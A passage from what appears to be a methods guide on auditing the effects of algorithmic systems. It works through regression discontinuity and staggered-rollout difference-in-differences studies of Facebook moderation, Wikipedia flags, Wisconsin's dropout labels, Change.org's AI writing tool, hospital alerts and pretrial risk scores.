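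Violations fell partly because people commented less. Deletion cut the number of later comments in short threads by about 13, from a typical 28. First-time offenders posted 4.6 fewer comments in the following week, a 35% drop from the average of 13 among users just below the threshold. Moderation actions against them fell by 0.117 from 0.23, or about 51%. If violations had fallen only in proportion to comments, the drop would have been 0.08. So people posting less could account for roughly two thirds of the effect, and fewer violations per comment for the rest.

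Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that users soon went back to commenting as before but kept breaking fewer rules. The lasting drop in rule-breaking has good support among first-time offenders. The recovery in commenting is less certain, because the 28-day estimate, a reduction of 2.0 comments, has an interval from −10.1 to 6.1, which is compatible with both a full recovery and a larger loss than in the first week.

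The outcome measure is a bigger concern because the study counts a violation only when Facebook hides or deletes a comment, so the moderation system's own detections partly determine how effective it appears. A user who learned to phrase threats in ways the model misses would appear to have stopped making them. Independent readers could have labelled a sample of later comments to check for this. Cheng worked at Meta, which owns Facebook, and West's laboratory had received gifts from the company. These ties do not make the estimates wrong, but an outsider would need Meta's cooperation to repeat the analysis because the scores are internal to Facebook.

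Facebook already hides comments that score just below the deletion threshold, so the study estimates the effect of deleting a comment instead of hiding it, not the full effect of moderation compared with leaving the comment alone. Deletion also comes with a warning, and the design cannot separate the effect of removing the text from the effect of the warning. Repeat offenders lose the right to post for a day, and the analysis leaves out that day.

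### When a null result is informative

For first-time offenders, the hiding estimate comes from about 723,000 users, and its interval excludes any reduction greater than 0.011 moderation actions in the first week, which is less than a tenth of the effect of deletion. An auditor can reasonably conclude that hiding the milder comments near the lower threshold barely changed these users' behaviour that week. Hiding worse comments might have a larger effect. The estimate also does not show whether hiding protected the people who would otherwise have read the comments.

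Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, studied the effect of filtering on readers instead. In two randomized trials on the neighbourhood platform Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users, filters cut views of offensive comments by 12% and views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither trial detected a change in how often people visited or how much they posted, including how much offensive content they wrote. The trials support the Facebook result only indirectly, because they randomized who saw offensive content rather than whose content the platform hid.

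A visible correction may not deter users from posting misleading content again either. On X, an algorithm scores fact-checking notes written by users, and the site displays those that reach 0.4. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) compares posts whose notes scored between 0.3 and 0.5, and estimates that displaying a note made the post 103.4% more likely to be deleted. But *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports no detectable change in what corrected users posted later, even when it compares only posts whose notes scored at least 0.35. An audit that measured only whether corrected posts were deleted would have suggested a much larger change in behaviour.

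### Flags on Wikipedia

Facebook's software acts automatically, but a similar score on Wikipedia only draws a volunteer's attention to an edit. A model called ORES estimates the probability that an edit is damaging, and an interface called RCFilters puts coloured flags on edits that score above set thresholds. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) studied 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. Halfaker had helped develop ORES.

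The design is sharp, like Stanford's, but many volunteers may never see a given flag because they have to switch RCFilters on and can choose which colours to see. The study therefore estimates the effect of having a flag under normal use, which is smaller than the flag's effect on a volunteer who sees it.

Even so, the flags strongly influenced volunteers, who reverted (undid) 5.5% to 5.8% of edits just below the "maybe damaging" threshold and about 17% of those just above it. At the "likely damaging" threshold, the rate rose from about 25% to about 47%.

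The study's main question was whether flags reduce unfair suspicion. Volunteers who cannot check every edit tend to look hardest at people without an account and at account holders whose lack of a user page suggests they are new. A flag could draw attention to bad edits by trusted editors whom volunteers would otherwise ignore.

| Editor | Flag | Reverted without flag | Reverted with flag |
|---|---|---|---|
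| No account | Maybe damaging | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Account | Maybe damaging | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| No account | Likely damaging | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Account | Likely damaging | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Account, no user page | Maybe damaging | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Account and user page | Maybe damaging | 4.0% | 7.4% |

The gap between editors with and without accounts shrank from 8.9 to 4.9 points at the lower threshold, and from 18.0 to 5.7 points at the higher one. It shrank because volunteers reverted more edits by account holders; they did not revert fewer edits by people without accounts. Among account holders, however, flagging widened the gap between those with and without a user page from 1.6 to 10.7 points. A third threshold, "very likely damaging", slightly widened the gap between editors with and without accounts. But bots on some editions automatically revert edits at that threshold, so the jump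 there may not measure the effect of the flag.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues also looked for "controversial" reverts, which a third person later undid, and treat them as a sign of an unfair decision. Among reverted edits by people without accounts, the share of controversial reverts fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely damaging" threshold. They read this as evidence that flags made moderation more accurate. But the flag also raised the number of reverts, so by this measure an editor without an account was more likely to be unfairly reverted. Multiplying the shares by the revert rates in the table gives about 1.0 controversial revert per 100 edits without a flag and 1.4 with one.

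The jump could also overstate how much flags change moderation overall. Suppose that without flags, volunteers would revert 100 of 1,000 edits on each side of a threshold. With flags, they revert 150 above it and, because their time is limited, only 50 below it. The revert rates now differ by 10 percentage points, but the total is still 200 reverts. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare Wikipedia before and after the launch, which would have helped settle this, but revert rates varied too much over time.

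### A dropout label in Wisconsin

Schools respond to scores more slowly and may not record how they respond. In 2012 Wisconsin introduced the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which uses more than 40 characteristics of each student and their school to predict whether the student will finish high school on time. It labels about 11% of students high risk, 6% moderate risk and the rest low risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2023) evaluated DEWS with nearly a decade of data on over 200,000 students.

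DEWS adds a margin of error, nearly always about 0.03, to each student's predicted probability of graduating. It labels the student high risk if the total is still below 0.785. Perdomo and colleagues compared students just below that threshold with students just above it, who were labelled moderate risk. They estimated that the high-risk label raised the on-time graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2.0 to 11.6), and that a moderate-risk label rather than a low-risk one raised it by 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

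Although the study covers more than 200,000 students, the high-risk estimate relies on the 1,888 whose adjusted scores were within 0.01 of the threshold. Doubling that distance halves the estimate to 2.4 points. The interval implies a standard error of about 3.5 points. For a study to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the effect normally has to be at least 2.8 times the standard error, which here is nearly 10 points. Perdomo and colleagues note that even 5 points is roughly the gap in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. It would be surprising if a label on a website had an effect that large, and the study had little chance of detecting a smaller one.

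The null result for hiding comments rules out all but tiny benefits, while the Wisconsin result is consistent with a large benefit, no effect or slight harm.

The label is also several steps away from any help. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first, but did not require it. About two thirds of districts logged on to the website at least once a year. The main analysis includes only districts that did so, but a login does not show that anyone gave a student a tutor. Suppose the label raises the share of students with a tutor from 30% to 50%, and tutoring raises on-time graduation by 10 points. Then:

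effect of the label = change in the chance of help × effect of the help = 0.20 × 10 = 2 points

Detecting an effect of 2 points would take about 24 times as many students near the threshold, which means more than 90 year-groups in Wisconsin instead of the four the study used. If the state had recorded which students had a tutor, a fuzzy design could have estimated the effect of tutoring itself, provided that the label affected graduation in no other way. Without those records, an auditor cannot tell whether schools ignored the label or the help they gave didn't work.

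The proviso may not hold, because labels can harm students. *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023) describes an investigation by the news site The Markup, which found that schools had not properly trained staff to understand and respond to the labels. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Christopher Lyons, a Black graduate of a Kenosha high school, who said the label makes students of colour feel "like they automatically have less". If some students gained from extra tutoring and others lost confidence, the average effect could be near zero even though the label affected many of them.

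DEWS uses race as an input, and US civil rights law requires a government that treats people differently by race to show that doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. García Mathewson also reports that lawyers at the Center for Democracy & Technology and the American Civil Liberties Union doubted that Wisconsin could meet that standard if the system did not help students. The study's inconclusive estimate is a problem for the state if it has to justify its use of race, even though the study does not show that the system failed. Wisconsin DPI, the education department that ran DEWS, withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023 while it explored other tools for schools.

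### Accuracy without a detectable effect

The DEWS model was reasonably accurate. Nearly 97% of students with a low-risk label graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk. Given one student who graduated on time and one who did not, the score ranked the graduate higher 80% of the time.

The calculation for tutoring does not depend directly on that accuracy. A perfect prediction has no effect on a student if the school has no tutors, or if the counsellor already knew the student was struggling. Perdomo and colleagues found that small rural districts used the system less, and suggest this is because teachers there know their students personally. The score also predicts who will drop out, not who would benefit from help. A student with a 40% chance of graduating may need far more than a school can offer, while a student with an 80%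 chance may need only a few hours of tutoring.

A more accurate model might not have helped either. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the available data and another on only information about schools and districts. They then looked at the 11% of students each model rated most at risk. In the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the simpler model's group, so the full model was better at finding future dropouts. But if help raises every at-risk student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, giving it to either group produces the same number of extra graduates, about 360 a year in a state with 65,000 students per grade. They argue that Wisconsin's main difficulty is finding help that works rather than finding students at risk, since five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts.

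That argument assumes that help works equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested. Perdomo and colleagues found no clear differences between types of student, but their subgroups were even smaller than the main sample. Choosing by school would also overlook some students who need help. About 10% of students in their test data fell outside the simpler model's high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating on time.

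## Comparing sites that adopt a system at different dates

Operators rarely switch a system on everywhere at once, so they often create a comparison group without intending to. A hospital group trains the staff of one hospital before moving on to the next, and a platform launches a feature in one country months before another. An auditor can use this staggered rollout to compare places that have the system with places still waiting for it. The resulting estimate can cover every case the system reaches, while a threshold study covers only cases close to the threshold.

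The basic method is difference-in-differences. Suppose Hospital A introduces an alert, and mortality among its high-risk patients falls from 20% to 15%. Over the same months, mortality at Hospital B, which has no alert, falls from 10% to 8%. Something other than the alert lowered deaths at B and may have lowered them at A too, so the auditor subtracts B's change from A's:

effect = (15 − 20) − (8 − 10) = −3 points

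The estimand is the average effect on adopting sites after adoption. Nobody can observe what Hospital A's later mortality would have been without the alert, so the design estimates it as 20 − 2 = 18%.

### Parallel trends

That step relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that mortality at both hospitals would have changed by the same amount without the alert. The hospitals can have different mortality rates, but the result depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. Hospital B's mortality fell by 2 points, which is also a fall of one fifth. If A's mortality would also have fallen by a fifth without the alert, it would have reached 16%, and the alert prevented 1 death per 100 patients instead of 3.

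Analysts usually check this comparison with an event-study plot. For each week or month, they estimate how much the gap between the two groups differs from its size just before adoption. The estimates for earlier periods should be near zero, and those for later periods show whether the effect appears at once, grows or fades. A flat line before adoption is useful evidence, but wide intervals can hide a trend, and the earlier estimates cannot reveal a reform that starts on the same day as the system.

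People may also respond before the launch date. Nurses who have just taken a training course may watch their patients more closely before the software is switched on. This anticipation lowers mortality in the baseline period and makes the alert look less useful than it is. Analysts can correct for this by using a baseline from before the training. Ulloa-Pérez, Bair and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* that some methods let the analyst allow for a set number of periods of anticipation, while others assume there is none.

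### A writing tool on Change.org

In 2023 the petition site Change.org added an AI tool that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access from October, eleven weeks before users in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used Australia as the control in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. Their main analysis covers 279,131 petitions from the 65 weeks before anyone had the tool and the eleven weeks when only Australians lacked it.

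| Measure | Typical level | Estimated effect of access (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +53.6 words (47.1 to 60.2) |
| Median reading level | US grade 8 | +1.5 grades (1.1 to 1.8) |
| Average similarity between petitions, from −1 to 1 | 0.24 | +0.056 (0.049 to 0.063) |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | about 35% | −2.5 points (−6.4 to 1.3) |

The share of petitions that reached ten signatures did not improve either. But independent raters found the petitions produced with access to the tool better written and more persuasive, so someone auditing only the text would have concluded that the tool was a success.

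As with the flags on Wikipedia, these estimates include people who never used the tool. Based on a detector the team built for its output, the tool appears to have written more than half of the petitions once it was available. If it wrote half and did not affect the rest, its effect on the petitions it wrote would be double the estimate, and the upper end of the interval would be an improvement of about 2.7 points. The study therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

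Corpus and colleagues left out the 26 weeks before the full launch, when Change.org was testing versions of the tool on an unknown share of users. This keeps the tests out of the baseline, but the countries could have diverged for other reasons during that half-year. With a single control country, anything unusual in Australia also affects the estimate, such as the national referendum on 14 October 2023, in the second week of the comparison. The team repeated the analysis with a weighted combination of control countries that included New Zealand and India and got similar results, so something peculiar to Australia is less likely to be the explanation.

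Their data also show why a before-and-after comparison needs a control. Among 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition, the second did worse than the first. The odds of a comment within 30 days fell by 25% for writers who gained access to the tool between the two petitions, by 18% for those who had access for neither, and by 34% for those who had it for both. The largest fall was among people who had access both times, so gaining access does not explain the decline well, although Corpus and colleagues read these results as a link between access and worse outcomes.

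### When an early site becomes the control

The Change.org comparison stops before Australians got the tool, so its control group was untreated throughout. In a longer rollout, sites adopt one after another, and analysts have usually put them all into one regression with site and period effects:

Y_it = α_i + λ_t + β D_it + ε_it

Here Y_it is the outcome at site i in period t, α_i captures lasting differences between sites, λ_t captures changes common to all sites, and ε_it is the remaining error. D_it is 1 once a site has the system and 0 before. The coefficient β can be a badly wrong estimate of the system's effect, although analysts have read it as that effect because D_it marks adoption.

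Suppose two sites each treat 10 patients in time each week without the system. The early site adopts it in period 2 and the late site in period 3.

| Site | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early site | 10 | 12 (effect 2) | 16 (effect 6) |
| Late site | 10 | 10 | 12 (effect 2) |

Between periods 1 and 2, the late site is a valid control, and the comparison gives the right answer of 2. Between periods 2 and 3, the late site adopts while the early site's status stays the same, so the regression uses the early site as a control:

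(12 − 10) − (16 − 12) = 2 − 4 = −2

The late site gained 2 patients, but the estimate is negative because the calculation subtracts the growth in the early site's effect. In this example the regression gives the two comparisons equal weight, so β is exactly 0, even though the system helped at every site in every period it ran, by an average of 3.3 patients.

If the early site's effect had stayed at 2, the second comparison would have given 2 − 0 = 2, and the regression would have been right. The regression can go wrong when effects change with time since adoption, as they often will. Staff may learn to use an alert well or start to ignore it. A fading effect causes the opposite error. If the early site's effect had shrunk from 6 to 2, the second comparison would have given 2 + 4 = 6.

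### Comparing only with sites that have not adopted

The economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published an estimator in 2021 that never uses a treated site as a control. It groups sites by adoption date. For the group that adopted in period g, it estimates a separate effect in each later period t:

effect(g, t) = average change from period g − 1 to t in that group − average change from g − 1 to t among sites still untreated in period t

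The analyst can also restrict the controls to sites that never adopt. Suppose a third site in the example never adopts and stays at 10. The estimator then recovers all three effects: 2 and 6 at the early site, and 2 at the late one. Without the third site, no untreated site remains in period 3, so the estimator can recover only the first effect.

Analysts still have to average the separate effects, and they can do so in more than one sensible way. Counting each site and period equally gives (2 + 6 + 2) ÷ 3 = 3.3. Averaging within each site first gives (4 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3. Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues show that popular methods average the effects differently, so two valid analyses of one rollout can produce different estimates.

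A stacked design fixes the same problem with an ordinary regression. For each adoption date, the analyst builds a dataset of the sites that adopt on that date and the sites that stay untreated throughout a fixed window around it. The analyst then aligns the datasets by time since adoption and analyses them together, with separate site and period effects for each dataset. An untreated site can appear in several datasets, so the analyst has to adjust the standard errors for the repetition. Unless the analyst sets the weight of each dataset, the regression determines it.

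In *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, Alenezi (2026) tested three estimators against a known effect in a simulation of 5,000 software teams. In the simulation, 30% of teams never adopt AI tools, and the rest adopt them in week 16, 24 or 32. Alenezi ran each adopting team twice with the same random draws, once with the tools and once without, and took the difference as the true effect.

| Estimator | Effect on share of releases that fail, in points (95% interval) | Effect on log of release frequency (95% interval) |
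|---|---|---|
| True effect | 4.14 | 0.194 |
| Before and after, adopters only | 4.53 (4.40 to 4.67) | 0.197 (0.194 to 0.200) |
| Regression with site and period effects | 3.82 (3.65 to 3.95) | 0.164 (0.160 to 0.167) |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 4.33 (4.07 to 4.63) | 0.194 (0.189 to 0.198) |

The usual regression's estimates were 8% too low for failures and 16% too low for frequency, and its intervals excluded the true effects. These errors are much smaller than in the two-site example, probably because many teams never adopted and the effects levelled off after about twelve weeks. The before-and-after comparison wrongly attributed a general rise in defects to the tools. All the simulated teams share the same background trend, so the exercise tests the estimators' arithmetic but not the parallel trends assumption.

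Corrected estimators also need many sites, not just many records. In Alenezi's simulation, a study with 48 teams had an 89% chance of detecting the 4-point effect on failures. A similar chance of detecting whether that effect differed between stronger and weaker teams required 384 teams. Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues simulated programmes that clinics adopt as a whole. With 30 clinics, 95% intervals for the overall effect contained the true value less than 95% of the time under every method tested, and adding patients at the same clinics did not reliably reduce bias.

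### Kaiser Permanente's deterioration alert

Kaiser Permanente introduced an alert for deteriorating patients across its hospitals in northern California between August 2016 and January 2019. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) evaluated the rollout at 19 hospitals, excluding two pilot sites. Every hour, a model estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. Ward staff do not see this estimate, but when it reaches 8%, specially trained nurses at a remote site review the patient's record and call a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and contacts the doctor.

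Hospitals still waiting for the system had no alerts, so Escobar used stored records to work out when their patients would have triggered one. Patients in both groups had therefore crossed the same level of predicted risk. The comparison covered 15,487 such hospital stays with the system running and 28,462 without it.

In the first group, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of the alert, compared with 20.4% in the second. Escobar adjusted for lasting differences between hospitals, a smooth trend over time, and patients' age, diagnosis and severity of illness. The adjusted risk of death was 16% lower with the system (relative risk 0.84, 95% interval 0.78 to 0.90). Escobar estimates that the system led to 3.0 fewer deaths per 1,000 eligible patients (interval 1.2 to 4.8).

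The adjustment for time matters here. Mortality fell after activation at all 19 hospitals, by 4 to 7 points at the first six and by 5 to 14 points at the last six. It would be odd for the newest users to benefit most. The late hospitals had only 71 to 385 patients each after activation, so chance explains part of the pattern. But their "before" periods stretch back more than three years, and a general decline in deaths over that time would make the raw falls overstate the alert's effect. Escobar also counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors, which may overstate survival at hospitals that switched on the alert shortly before the study ended.

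The study predates the Callaway and Sant'Anna estimator, and its model resembles the usual regression with site and period effects. Every hospital eventually adopted the system, so hospitals already using it must have served partly as controls for later adopters. The true reduction in deaths was probably larger than 16% if the benefit grew as staff gained experience, and smaller if staff grew tired of the alerts. Rerunning the analysis with only hospitals that had not yet adopted the system as controls would help show whether the 16% estimate is biased.

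### Reforms that arrive with the software

Along with the software, Kaiser gave each active hospital rapid response nurses who were on duty around the clock and had no patients of their own, and it trained staff in new procedures for emergencies and palliative care. The estimate therefore covers the whole package, as it does for the alert at Stanford. Van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, rated the Kaiser study at moderate risk of bias and found that none of the trials they assessed had controlled for the training and new workflows that came with the alerts.

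Escobar could not find the mechanism either. Treatments and the frequency of vital sign checks did not differ between the groups in any clinically important way, and Escobar concedes that a broad change in hospital culture might explain the results.

Patients who never triggered an alert offer a partial test, because a general improvement in care should have helped them too. Their mortality barely changed (relative risk 0.97, interval 0.93 to 1.02), which is also some reassurance that the alerts did not draw staff away from other patients. But their admissions to intensive care fell by 6% (interval 1% to 11%). The alerts cannot have caused that directly, so something else probably changed at these hospitals as well. I expect extra nurses to help the sickest patients most, so this test cannot separate the effect of the staffing from that of the model.

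A Korean study has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 164,761 admissions at three hospitals that introduced an alert without extra staff or a compulsory response, so far fewer other changes came with it. Afterwards, cardiac arrests on the wards were 21% lower (interval 4% to 35%) and deaths in hospital were 15% lower (10% to 21%).

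Kim and colleagues describe the rollout as staggered, but their main model leaves out the calendar year because hospitals with and without the alert overlapped only briefly. The model is therefore close to three before-and-after comparisons, and it would count any general improvement in Korean hospital care between 2022 and 2025 as an effect of the alert. In a second analysis that matched patients within the same hospital and year, they still found fewer deaths, but the interval for cardiac arrests ran from a 60% reduction to a 32% increase. Four of the nine authors work for the company that sells the alert.

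### Who adopts first

Managers may give a new system first to the sites that are performing worst. Suppose a hospital whose mortality is normally 20% has a bad year at 24% and receives the system as a result. The next year its mortality returns to 20%. The difference-in-differences estimate of the system's effect is then a 4-point reduction, because the control hospital had no bad year to recover from. An event-study plot would show the bad year as a spike just before adoption. Managers may instead start with the sites that are most ready, which may already be improving faster than the rest.

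The order in which Kaiser's hospitals adopted the system is fairly reassuring. The three hospitals with the highest expected number of deteriorating patients went first, in random order. Geography and the availability of training teams determined the order of the other 16. Expected numbers depend heavily on a hospital's size, so the fall in deaths is unlikely to be a recovery from one bad year.

The problem is worse when users decide for themselves when to adopt, as two workplace studies show. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set a target of doubling output with AI. Early adopters were more productive by nearly two standard deviations even before they had the tools. Comparing each developer with their own past removes that difference, and the basic model estimated a 42% gain from adoption. Adding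 month effects, which remove changes common to all developers, cut the estimate to 22%. Two estimators that use only developers who have not yet adopted as controls gave 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these last figures are too low because the estimators treat a steep rise in output in early 2026 as a general trend rather than an effect of AI. They may be right, but the estimated gain clearly depends on the choice of controls.

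Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, looked for a reason to adopt that was unrelated to a firm's prospects. They studied 5,414 firms that could buy the coding assistant GitHub Copilot from January 2023. Firms that adopted it had been hiring faster before they did. Simple comparisons around the adoption date linked Copilot to 5.1% less technical hiring but 1.8% more technical staff, and both trends had begun before adoption.

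Large firms find it easiest to buy new software during a scheduled contract review, and GitHub had set the review dates before Copilot's launch. Raymond and Dillon used those dates as an instrument for adoption. A year after its review, a firm was about 19 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than a firm still awaiting its review, and its monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. If reviews affect hiring only through Copilot, adoption cut quarterly technical hiring by 29% among compliers, the firms that adopted because their review came up.

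The researchers also tested for anticipation. Among firms without Copilot, about 4% adopted it each month until the review month, when the rate jumped. Reviews held before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring. Hospitals and public agencies also buy software under contracts, so an auditor of a decision system could look for renewal dates that determined when each site got the system.

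### Staff, dates and versions that change during a rollout

Staff who work at several sites can carry a system's effects to places that do not have it. Holdsworth and colleagues explain that nurses at Stanford spend most of the day in one unit, while doctors see patients in many. A doctor who learns from the Stanford alert in one unit to spot deterioration earlier will probably do so in other units too. If the alert lowers mortality by 4 points where it runs and by 1 point in the control units, difference-in-differences estimates a reduction of only 3 points. Comparing whole hospitals reduces this problem if few staff work at more than one. Staff rosters would let an auditor exclude units that share doctors.

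The official start date may also be wrong. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a company that lowered its monthly target for employees' use of an AI assistant from 200 queries to 100 in July 2025. Of 42 branches, 19 applied the new target at once, while 15 still enforced the old one in December. The usage logs confirmed when each branch switched, because employees' query counts clustered around 200 before the switch and around 100 after it. An auditor who dated the change from the headquarters memo would have counted many untreated branches as treated, which usually makes an effect look smaller. Logs of delivered alerts could provide the same check in a hospital.

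Model updates are harder to deal with. Suppose a vendor releases a better version in June. Sites that adopted in January will have used both versions, while sites that adopt in July will use only the new one. A larger effect at the early sites after June could come from the update or from six months of practice. A comparison with sites still waiting in June can help estimate what would have happened without any version, but it cannot separate the effect of the update from that of practice. Comparing the first month of use at sites that adopted just before and just after the release would help, as long as the sites are otherwise alike.

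Change.org avoided the problem by keeping its model and prompt fixed during the eleven-week comparison. The study by He and colleagues could not avoid it, because three new models came out during the study and the logs did not record which model each developer used. The study found no clear extra gain for AI users after any release, but only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last one, too few for a precise comparison. At Kaiser, engineers moved the score calculation to different software during the programme, so Escobar recalculated every patient's score in the same way. This made the patient groups comparable across hospitals and years, but Kaiser also improved its computing and procedures during the rollout, so the later hospitals may have received a better system than the first ones.

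## Studies of courts and child protection before and after a tool's introduction

A county court or child protection agency often starts using a system for every case on the same day, with no second site that has yet to adopt it. The obvious comparison is between cases just before that day and cases just after it. Studies in Texas, Kentucky and Pennsylvania all start from this comparison. The Kentucky and Pennsylvania studies add other comparisons to separate the tool's effects from those of the changes that came with it.

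### Travis County starts scoring defendants

On 14 January 2013, Travis County, Texas, began calculating risk scores for people booked into its jail. The share of defendants with a score jumped by about 80 percentage points. An officer added up points for facts such as the defendant's age, employment and past failures to appear in court, and the total determined whether the defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk. The officer often recommended release or detention, but a judge made the decision.

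*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) uses regression discontinuity in time, which treats the launch date as a threshold. The running variable is the number of days between the launch and a defendant's booking, and the estimated effect is again the gap between two fitted lines, here on launch day. The policy raised the use of non-financial bonds, which let defendants go home without paying, by an estimated 6.5% and lowered pretrial detention by an estimated 8.5%, but neither effect lasted beyond two months.

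In an earlier version of the study, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018) report that non-financial bonds rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, from about 64%, and detention fell by about 3 points. These averages include people who never got a score, so if the policy affected only those who did, its effect on them was about a quarter larger.

The 2018 version found no increase in rearrests for violent crime before trial, and its largest sample ruled out a rise of more than 2%. Rearrests for non-violent crime rose by about 1 percentage point, but only three of the six estimates were significant at the 10% level. If that rise came entirely from the extra 3 in 100 defendants the policy kept out of jail, police rearrested about one in three of them. That is a high rate for people judges had chosen to release, so chance may explain part of the rise.

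### Why a date is a weaker threshold than a score

The number of defendants booked near 14 January 2013 is fixed, whereas an auditor of the Stanford alert could wait for more patients with scores near 65. Travis County booked about 75 people a day. At that rate, a simple comparison of averages needs about a month of bookings on each side of 14 January for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point rise in bonds. A comparison of two fitted lines needs about four months on each side, by which time the effect in Travis County had disappeared.

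Other things can also change during a window of several months, such as the start of a police campaign or crowding in the jail. The Travis launch came soon after the Christmas and New Year holidays, when the mix of arrests may be unusual. Comparisons across a score threshold are less exposed to this problem, because patients who score 64 and those who score 66 both arrive throughout the year, so any passing event affects both groups.

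Temporary events also make estimates look more precise than they are. If judges release more people during two weeks when the jail is full, the change affects about 1,000 defendants, and a standard error that treats them as independent cases will be too small. Sloan and colleagues repeated their analysis allowing for correlation between the outcomes of defendants booked on the same day and got similar results, but that adjustment doesn't account for correlation from one day to the next.

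The study's best evidence against these problems is a placebo test that repeated the analysis with 910 false launch dates, all before the real one. The real estimate for bonds was larger than about 98% of the false estimates, and the real fall in detention was larger than about 96% of them. Changes this large were therefore unusual for the county. However, false dates a day apart use nearly the same defendants, so the 910 results amount to far fewer independent tests.

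The design estimates the effect only at the launch. To see how the effect changed over time, Sloan and colleagues compared successive two-month periods, which requires the stronger assumption that nothing else changed bond rates in those months. They suggest that judges paid attention to the scores just after being trained and then lost interest. The scores may instead have kept their effect while something else brought bond rates back down. In either case, an auditor who stopped after eight weeks would have reported a success and missed the later decline.

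### Kentucky's 2011 bail reform

Kentucky already had risk scores when it changed its bail law on 8 June 2011. Officers converted a score of 0 to 24 points into a low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24) risk level, which they could mention to the judge in a phone call of a few minutes. The new law required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. It recommended that they release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money (called "lenient bail" in this research), but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. It also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences.

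Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) compares outcomes before and after the reform. As Sloan and colleagues summarise her results, risk assessment changed how judges set bail, and more defendants missed court dates or committed crimes before trial. There was some evidence that the effects faded. The estimate covers the whole reform, so it does not show which part of the law changed judges' decisions.

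Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation. The study covers about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the score's formula did not change. Albright left out the offences for which police were now supposed to issue citations, because the law had changed which of those suspects reached a judge.

Albright's first estimate is a difference-in-differences that uses high-risk cases as the control group because they never received a recommendation. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk cases given lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points relative to that group, from a base of 31%, an increase of about half. The formula had last changed in March 2011, which left less than three months of pre-treatment data to check for parallel trends.

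### Subtracting the jump that was already there

The recommendation stopped at 14 points, and after the reform, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below that threshold than just above it. This difference combines the effect of the recommendation with the effects of two other changes at the same score. Officers describe a defendant with 13 points as moderate risk and one with 14 as high risk, and judges may respond to that label alone. The share of defendants with a previous felony conviction also jumps, from around 40% to around 60%.

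The label and the difference in convictions both existed before the law, when no defendant had a recommendation. A differences-in-discontinuities design uses that earlier period to remove them:

1. Estimate the jump at the threshold after the law. It was 12.7 points, from the recommendation, the label and the convictions.
2. Estimate the jump at the same threshold before the law. It was 6.5 points, from the label and the convictions.
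3. Subtract the second from the first, which leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.

Only 16% of defendants just above the threshold received lenient bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%. The subtraction is valid only if the label and the convictions had the same effect on decisions in both periods.

### How often judges already used the risk levels

The law may have violated that condition. It made the risk levels compulsory, so if some judges had never heard them before, the label had a weaker effect in the earlier period. Part of the 6.2 points would then be due to the label.

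Because nobody recorded what officers and judges discussed on the phone, Albright inferred it from the other threshold, between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not.

| Threshold | Jump in lenient bail before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

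After the law, every judge was supposed to hear the level, so 9.9 points is the full effect of the "low risk" label compared with "moderate risk". Before the law, the jump was 7.9 points. If the judges who ignored the levels would have responded to them as strongly as the others did, the ratio gives the share of cases in which judges already used them:

share of cases = 7.9 ÷ 9.9 = 0.80

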